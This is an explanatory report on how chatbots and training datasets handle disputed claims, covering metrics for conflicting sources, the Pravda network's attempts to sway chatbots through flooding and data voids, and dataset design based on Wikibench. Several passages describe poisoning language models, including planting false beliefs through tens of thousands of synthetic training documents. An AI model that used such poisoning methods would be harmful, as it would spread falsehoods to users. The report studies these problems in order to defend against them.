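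ConflictScore, which Liu and colleagues introduced in June 2026, measures how often an answer makes claims on which the source documents disagree. A model splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with every document. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims that are conflicted. A second score takes the documents that either support or contradict each claim, calculates the share that contradict it, and averages that share over all claims.

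Suppose a chatbot retrieves three documents about the Velm. Two attribute the decline in salmon to the dam and one attributes it to warmer water, but all three say the dam opened in 1990. The chatbot answers, "The dam opened in 1990. It caused most of the decline in salmon." No document contradicts the first claim. Two support the second and one contradicts it, so the main score is 1/2 and the second score is (0 + 1/3) ÷ 2, or about 0.17, where lower is better. If the second sentence were "Two sources blame the dam, while the agency blames warmer water", both scores could fall to zero, because a document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim.

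Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting documents on 100 controversial questions and asked them for three-paragraph reports. Between 50 and 56 percent of the claims were conflicted. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute lowered this share from 51.3 to 50.2 percent for GPT-5.4-Mini but raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 percent for Qwen3.

Part of that result may come from how the metric splits sentences. If it separates "The review blames the dam" from "The agency blames warmer water", it can count both as conflicted, although together they describe the dispute much as Wikipedia's editors did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The true share of reports that hide a disagreement could therefore be well below half. The metric also treats all documents as equally reliable, so one conspiracy website can make a settled fact look contested. Two of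 the tested models were smaller versions of a 2026 model, and none was among the strongest now available.

The score was more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9 percent of questions correctly from search results. Prompting the model to pay attention to the evidence raised accuracy to 86.8 percent, and showing it the conflicts in its first answer raised accuracy to 89.0 percent.

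The feedback also caused some mistakes. One question was whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing it was illegal too.

### Arguments on controversial questions

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models, all now old, on questions where people disagree about values as well as facts. They took 107 American debates from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s ProCon website, reworded the questions neutrally and told each model to pick a side. The models saw either no arguments, equal numbers for each side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or arguments for one side only. Five models answered the whole set. The other four, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, answered only the ten questions that most divided the first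 five.

The models' answers usually moved toward whichever side had more arguments, but a single opposing argument could change them greatly. When Llama 3.1 405B received only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, it answered against the law every time. When the researchers added one argument in favor, it did so only 6.7 percent of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved the answer by more than 50 percentage points on at least one question.

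Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83 percent of trials where the prompt contained no arguments. It stopped refusing when the prompt included arguments, even evenly balanced ones. Asking a chatbot for its opinion without web search may therefore be a poor way to predict how it answers with search turned on.

In Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment, one argument could outweigh three, while in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, two copies of a claim outweighed one better source. Neither result matches due weight, and a model can't judge due weight from four passages unless the search picked them to be representative. Triedman and Shmatikov also forced models to choose a side, so answers would probably swing less in a chatbot that could describe both.

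### The Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to influence chatbots through the documents they find is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network had about 150 sites and did no reporting of its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It republished material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials through what NewsGuard called "seemingly independent websites" (quoted in Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*).

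NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 percent and were inconclusive in 18.2 percent.

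Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately targeting AI systems. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence that someone in Russian propaganda had the idea of influencing AI, but it doesn't show that the network's operators built it for that purpose or that it worked.

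People outside Russia have tried something similar. Wullman (2026) reported in *124 reports in nine days* that the Israeli-backed Hanover Institute published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, using technology designed to get chatbots to cite them.

A claim can also gain credibility when a better-known site repeats it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia editors had been citing Pravda sites, which may have let claims from sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik get around restrictions on those outlets. If a model gives more weight to established sources, a claim that appears in one of them may influence its answer more than many copies on unknown sites.

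### Flooding or missing coverage

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes NewsGuard's explanation and argues that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site.

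Nearly all of those citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Broad questions about widely debunked claims rarely produced any. According to the study, successful flooding would have affected answers to all types of question.

They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. The last complaint seems to conflict with NewsGuard's separate figure for debunked answers, but outsiders can't check how it sorted the answers. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 33.5 and 5 percent.

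Flooding and missing coverage can both contribute. A network that publishes millions of articles will supply much of what a search finds on a topic that nobody else covers, and the study acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose. Flooding should also work best where there is little competition, so its absence from answers to broad questions is weak evidence that nobody is trying it. The study does show that someone asking a general question about the war in Ukraine was unlikely to get a Pravda story presented as fact.

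The study's figures also suggest that counting Pravda citations misses most of the answers that support false claims. Only four of the 21 such answers used a Pravda link to support the claim. In the other 17, the claim may have come from another website or from training, or the model may have made it up.

Newer tests have given mixed results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, found in August that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false claims from foreign states. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse but still pushed back most of the time. In July, the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims from another Russian propaganda outlet. InternetUA reported that about one in six answers supported the claims and 52 percent rebutted them.

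The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids, in this case claims that Russian state-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of them and Mistral in 71 percent. Both models are newer than those in the 2025 audits, although neither is the strongest available.

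However, answers counted as repeating a claim even if they flagged or contradicted it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 percent and presented it as true in 28 percent. For Mistral, the figures were 20 percent and 48 percent. Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about 20 percent of all its answers on these claims, and Mistral in about 34 percent. Those rates are high, but they apply to questions that GDI chose because reliable coverage was missing.

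One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. GDI says it had not. Claude reported the Russian Defense Ministry's claim and added that it had found the claim only in Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. Mistral's answers across eight attempts ranged from saying it had found no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact.

GDI suggests blocking known propaganda sites, but its own test gives that idea little support. Blocking a list of 191 sites cut the number of answers for which they appeared in Claude's search results from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. The remaining pages may have carried the same claims. Blocking also matters for training, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers exclude the Pravda network's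 sites from its training data.

### Counting origins instead of copies

Wikipedia's editors have long had to deal with copied text, such as a press release printed by ten newspapers. The extra copies don't make the press release more credible. Wikipedia's notability guideline, which editors use to decide whether a subject should have its own article, requires sources that are independent of the subject and normally counts a news story reprinted by many papers as a single source.

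A retrieval system could follow the same rule. Suppose it finds seven documents on the decline in the Velm's salmon:

| Documents | Where the finding comes from | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 review | Research published up to 2018 | Dam |
| A 2021 university survey | The university's own fish tagging | Dam |
| The fisheries agency's report | The agency's own analysis | Warmer water |
| Four news articles | The agency's press release | Warmer water |

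Five of the seven documents blame warmer water and two blame the dam. But the five all repeat one agency's finding, so grouping the documents by origin leaves three findings, two of which blame the dam. A model given all seven passages would probably favor warmer water if it behaved like the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested. If it is given one passage from each origin, no finding is repeated, and it can more easily report that two studies blame the dam and the agency disagrees.

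If the university had published the survey in 2015, the review might already have included it, in which case the two would not be fully independent. Software that only compares wording would miss the overlap, because a review and a survey share little text.

Removing duplicates by comparing their wording can also discard too much. Two laboratories may report the same measurement in nearly identical sentences, and deleting one report would lose a real confirmation. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is harder in realistic systems than in their experiment, and that it should take into account who the sources are. A developer could pass one copy to the model with a note of who issued it and how many outlets carried it. Grouping copies by origin doesn't show whether the origin is reliable, so the system would still need something like Wikipedia's source list.

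Copies are especially hard to spot when reputable outlets make them. In October 2026 the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had made up survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that *The New York Times*, Decision Desk HQ and other poll aggregators had already picked up the firm's numbers, and that the numbers appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 races in the US midterms. A system that counted websites would have found several respected sources for the same poll, but tracing the numbers back would have led to one firm that, by its own account, had no formal credentials.

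In a data void, grouping reports by origin can't reverse the result because nobody has published the other side. The reports that Claude found about Volnoye all led back to Russia's Defense Ministry, which had an obvious interest in the answer, and Claude found none that disputed the claim. A system that tracked origins could recognize this and tell the user, as Claude did, that no independent source had confirmed the claim.

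## Building datasets that keep sources and disagreement

A chatbot can report a dispute only if its data includes both sides, and data preparation often removes one. When several people label the same item for an AI dataset and disagree, developers commonly keep the majority's answer and discard the rest.

### How Wikibench stores a disagreement

Volunteers who patrol Wikipedia for bad edits use AI tools to decide what to check first. Halfaker and Geiger estimated that reviewing the 290,000 daily edits to all editions would take 483 hours of work a day, and that a model called ORES reduces this by 90 percent. ORES learned from labels that volunteers had entered on a separate website, where one person judged each edit and nobody could discuss the answer.

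*Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that moves this work into Wikipedia. An editor who is already checking an edit sees a small panel for recording whether the edit damaged the article and whether its author meant well. The editor can add a note or mark the answer as low confidence. These answers are the editor's individual label, which only that editor can change.

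Each edit also has a primary label, which is meant to record the group's consensus. The first person to label the edit sets the primary label. Anyone can change it later, and the system then notifies the people who labeled the edit before. Wikibench never calculates the primary label by majority, because Wikipedia's editors don't settle disputes by counting votes.

Suppose someone changes "reduced" to "destroyed" in the sentence about the Velm's salmon. Ana and Chen label the edit harmless, and Ben labels it damaging. Ben points out that the river still has salmon, Chen switches sides, and they change the primary label to "damaging". Ana keeps her own label. The dataset now has a usable answer and a record that one of three people rejected it. A majority vote before the discussion would have recorded only "harmless".

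Kuo and colleagues tested the system for a week with 12 English Wikipedia editors. They asked each person for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days, and offered $150. The group labeled 757 edits, and 57 percent of these were labeled by at least two people.

Recording confidence separately was useful. When people disagree and are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous, but when they are confident, they probably hold different views about what Wikipedia should look like. In one such case, some participants called an edit to a link damaging because it broke the style guidelines, while others thought it made the sentence easier to read. More discussion might resolve disagreements where people are unsure, but a dataset should probably just keep the confident ones.

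The participants also changed the project's rules. An argument about whether too many links "damage" an article led them to rewrite the definition of damage so that an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is "not damaging" by default. They also added a warning that the data were not a representative sample of Wikipedia's edits.

To check the primary labels, the researchers had participants relabel 90 edits that had already been labeled on the old website. The two sets of labels differed on 33 edits. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without seeing either set, and their conclusions matched the new Wikibench labels more often than the old ones. This is encouraging, but the test was small and compared one discussion among Wikipedia editors with another. It shows that the new labels better reflect the community's judgment, which matters for a tool the community will use,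 though it would not show that the community was right about a disputed fact.

Wikibench's labels changed the conclusion about which of two AI models was better at identifying damaging edits. The Wikimedia Foundation had built Revert-Risk to replace ORES, and trained it to predict which edits other people would undo. Revert-Risk beat ORES in almost all cases when tested against past reverts, but did worse when tested against Wikibench's labels. Given one damaging edit and one harmless one, ORES would rank the damaging edit as riskier 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for Revert-Risk. In one case Revert-Risk flagged an edit that removed vandalism, which the vandal had reverted. A developer who treats reverts as a sign of bad content will make the same mistake on contested articles, where people often revert good edits.

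Later work has extended the idea from data to tools. *Botender* (2025), which cites Wikibench, describes a system that helps communities design AI agents together by discussing particular cases. *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons* (2026) studies a failed AI tagging tool that the Foundation introduced on Commons, its library of free media, and eventually switched off after a mixed reception.

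Wikibench's labels describe edits, but its format would also suit claims. The claim "the dam caused most of the decline" could have the primary label "disputed", with each reviewer's own judgment, confidence and sources underneath. A developer who exported only the primary label would lose those details, much as Wikidata's simplified data loses qualifiers.

### What repeated documents do to a model

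Such labels are mainly useful for testing models. Training is harder to control, because a model learns from running text and nobody can directly specify which sentences it should learn as true.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how far training documents can change what a model asserts. The study used 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture.

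They then tested whether the model not only repeated the claim but also used it in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and they used a second model to argue against the claim over four turns.

For most claims, the trained model kept asserting the falsehood through all of this. Putting the claim in the prompt instead of training on it often changed the model's answers too, but the model tended to abandon the claim when challenged. Extra reasoning made little difference in a test on another model, Qwen3-32B. Its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

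The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of earlier work on the same method, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief. One direct question is therefore a poor test of what a model has learned about a contested claim.

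The false claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. One bad Wikipedia article is far below that, although copies and paraphrases on other sites add to the count. Half of the documents in the experiment also supported the same claim. In an ordinary training set of trillions of words, those documents would be a tiny fraction, and other text might contradict them.

Varied documents made a claim spread further into the model's indirect reasoning than paraphrases of one text did, though they made little difference to its answers to direct questions. The apparent credibility of the people in the documents hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model accepted the claim about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat.

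### Whether a model can learn which sources to trust

That last result seems to conflict with an earlier experiment. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases. They then trained a model on definitions of the aliases, such as a statement that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and on questions and answers that used the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living.

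Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the second never did. The model could therefore learn, without being told, that the first tag marked a reliable source.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but without questions to check them against. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag, because the tag's past accuracy had changed how much it learned from new text.

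The effect appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters, and it was small and inconsistent. When asked for the name behind an alias, models did even better with definitions that had a tag they had never seen than with those that had the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

The two studies may be compatible. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study, each tag was always an accurate guide to reliability, and the model could check this against other text. Slocum and colleagues changed the names in documents that all supported the same claim, so the model had no chance to learn that some names were more accurate than others. If this explanation is right, labeling a source "reliable" will do little unless the rest of the training text supports the label.

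Telling a model where each document came from has a clearer benefit. Developers usually remove documents' web addresses before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top of each document for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it.

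A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 percent with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to match the first model's score. The improvement is modest and each result comes from a single training run, but the improvement appeared in models of four sizes and on three collections of web text.

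The site names also gave users some control over the model's output. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model less likely to produce toxic text.

Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked about as well in training, so the main benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together, rather than from giving Wikipedia special weight. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that full web addresses sped up training, while scores for document quality made no noticeable difference. Developers should therefore keep a record of each document's source, which is easy, before spending much on rating quality. Neither study tested whether a model trained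 with addresses can later identify the source of a particular claim.

### One claim stored in three ways

A developer who wants to include the dispute over the Velm has at least these choices:

| Form | Text in the dataset | What a model would be expected to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | The Velm Dam caused most of the decline in salmon. | To blame the dam, and to favor removing it |
| Two attributed claims | A 2018 review attributes most of the decline to the dam. The national fisheries agency attributes it to warmer water. | To name both views when asked about the cause |
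| Attributed claims with a dispute label | The same two sentences, then: "As of March 2026, the cause is disputed." | To treat the cause as unsettled, even in answers to indirect questions |

The first expectation has the best support. Slocum and colleagues showed that a model trained on enough documents that consistently make a claim will assert that claim and act on it. A model would presumably learn contested claims at least as easily as the false ones they used, since contested claims are more plausible than most of those.

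The evidence on the second form is indirect. A model may learn the attribution along with the claim, or it may learn only the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that adding or removing named authorities barely changed how firmly a model held a claim, which is a reason to worry about the second possibility. They also cite earlier work suggesting that models resolve conflicts in their training text partly by how often each claim appears. If forty newspapers reprinted the agency's press release, the model might give warmer water as the cause even though the dataset described both views fairly in one article.

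The closest evidence for the third form comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose model learned to treat text differently according to its tag. Their tags marked reliability, whereas a dispute label should teach the model to learn the claim and who made it, but avoid stating it as fact. By analogy with the tags, the label would probably work better if the dataset also included examples of its use, such as questions about other disputed claims with answers that describe both sides.

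If reviewers miss most disputes, dispute labels could also teach a model that unlabeled claims are settled. Recording which claims reviewers have checked would help, because the dataset could then label some claims "checked and undisputed" and leave only unchecked claims without a label.

None of the experiments described here compared all three forms. A direct comparison would take fairly few resources. Researchers could invent a few hundred rivers in decline, store each dispute about the cause in one of the three forms, and train copies of the same model on equal numbers of documents. They could then ask each copy what caused each river's decline, who says so, and what a restoration plan should pay for first. Some of the rivers should have a settled cause, to check that the models haven't learned to call everything disputed.

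Until there are results, the third form is the best default for a dataset, because a developer can produce the other two from it. The label should be an ordinary sentence, so that data cleaning doesn't remove it, and should include a date, because disputes end.

### Keeping short-lived edits out of a snapshot

A snapshot can catch an article before editors have fixed a bad edit, and any label on the article then describes the faulty text. A false sentence that stands for two hours in a 30-day month has less than a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in a snapshot taken at a random moment that month. But if one article in a thousand contains a short-lived bad edit at any given time, a snapshot of a million articles will contain a thousand of them.

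Corrections made after a Wikipedia snapshot is taken don't reach models trained on that snapshot. A predictable snapshot schedule makes this worse, because someone can deliberately add a false claim just before the copy is made.

Developers can reduce the problem in several ways, each with a cost:

- They can wait some days before using a snapshot and drop any passage that editors have removed in the meantime. The data will be slightly older.
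- For each article, they can use the latest version that stood unchanged for a set period. On a fast-moving subject such as a war, this may select a very old version or none.
- They can take copies at unannounced times, which makes a planned edit harder to time but does nothing about accidental errors.
- They can store the revision number of every article, so that they can later check whether editors corrected a passage and when.

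The last measure takes the least work and makes the others easier. It also helps with the next training run, because a developer can look first at passages that changed soon after the previous snapshot.

Wikibench's participants ran into a small version of this problem when they noticed, partway through the study, that administrators had hidden some edits from public view after the group had labeled them. One participant suggested keeping these edits with the label "damaging". The group decided to remove them because outsiders could no longer check them, and set up a page where people could report other hidden edits. A published training set could do the same, and also list the withdrawn items so that anyone who downloaded an earlier version can delete them from their copy.

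These measures all depend on editors noticing a bad edit within days. They would not have helped with Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, which described the camp misleadingly for years. A rule that favors stable text might even have selected that version.

### Proposals for shared control

Someone has to decide what counts as disputed, when to withdraw an item and who hears complaints. At present this is usually the company that trains the model. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-based data set governance for AI*, a paper from the think tank Open Future, propose running datasets as a commons, a resource that a community manages together under agreed rules. They set out six principles:

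1. Share as much as possible, with the restrictions that are necessary.
2. Document where the data came from and how people assembled it.
3. Respect the choices of the people who created the data or whom it describes.
4. Protect the commons, including by returning some of the value that others make from it.
5. Maintain the quality of the data.
6. Set up trusted institutions and involve the affected communities.

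Data can be shared with limits on who can download it. Tarkowski and Warso point to both Wikipedia, which is open to all, and UK Biobank, which gives health researchers controlled access to sensitive records. They also consider Dolma, the Allen Institute's training dataset, to be run on commons principles, although some of its contents are not openly available.

Large open datasets already exist. The Signpost reported in 2025 on Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed. But these proposals ask for more than open text. Ben can download a dataset for free and still have no way to object to what it contains about the Velm.

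*Redefining Value* suggests combining community review with influence scores, which estimate how much each page or contributor affects a model's results on a chosen test. Reviewers could then start with the most influential pages. Yin notes that the scores don't explain why a page or contributor is influential. The scores also depend on the test. If its answer key gives a single cause for the salmon's decline, an article that states that cause as fact may score as more helpful than one that describes the dispute. Reviewers would need to check the test first, perhaps with something like Wikibench.

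Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) propose a more ambitious plan in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, which Wikimedia's Swiss chapter commissioned. They want large AI companies to credit the commons, disclose how they use it and contribute in return, and they want Wikimedia to help build public AI systems by 2030. One of their smaller ideas might be the most useful for contested claims. Companies could tell editors what people ask, where coverage is thin and which answers users rate poorly. If Wikipedia's editors learned that thousands of people asked chatbots about the Velm each week, they would know that a stale discussion about it deserved attention. The companies would have to aggregate the data carefully to protect users' privacy.

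The most obvious objection to these proposals is the amount of labor they require. In Wikibench's validation study, five people spent an estimated three hours each on 33 edits, or about 27 minutes of work per edit. At that rate, reviewing a million disputed claims would take about 450,000 hours, more than 200 people working full-time for a year. A leading AI company could pay for this, but volunteers could not do it on top of their other work. Wikibench's tools should make the work faster than in that study, which used ordinary wiki pages. Volunteers working alone and the later group also agreed on 57 of the 90 edits in the sample, so a project could collect two quick labels for every item and save discussion for the items where they differ.

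Discussion is also slow. The decision on the Anti-Defamation League took two months, and a developer with a training run next week won't wait that long. Wikibench partly avoids this problem because each item has a primary label as soon as someone labels it. But if nobody else looks at the item, the first person's label stands, just as the older wording stands when a request for comment goes stale. For disputed claims, it would be safer to mark the first label "provisional" until a second person confirms it.

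A group can capture a dataset as it can capture a wiki, particularly if it controls who joins and nobody can remove it. Keeping each reviewer's label separate from the primary label offers some protection. A faction might change every primary label, but as long as it can't edit other people's individual labels, outsiders can see that the primary labels no longer match what most reviewers said. The faction could still ban its critics from labeling anything new, so the project would also have to publish its bans. Public labels could also put pressure on reviewers to conform. One Wikibench participant worried that if the "big guys" labeled an edit one way, "the small guys will follow". Hiding other people's answers until each reviewer has submitted one would reduce that pressure while keeping the record public.

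The last objection is that AI companies are the most likely funders of a shared dataset, and they have an interest in what it contains, including disputed claims about copyright and about the companies themselves. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, warn that if Wikipedia comes to depend on a few AI firms, control will shift toward "those who can threaten to walk away". Wikipedia depends little on them so far. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, Wikimedia Enterprise brought in $8.3 million in the 2024–2025 financial year, 4 percent of the Foundation's revenue. A new dataset with no donors of its own would be much more vulnerable to pressure from its funders.

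Khattar and Kostakis propose a levy on heavy commercial use and a cap on the share of the budget that any one company or sector can provide. They would reserve some of the money for smaller language editions and community governance. The levy and the cap conflict, because a successful levy would raise the AI industry's share until it reached the cap. Long contracts would help, since a company committed to five years of payments can't threaten to leave over one label. The money could also go to a separate fund whose board has no company representatives, so that the people who decide whether a claim is disputed never negotiate with the companies that pay them.
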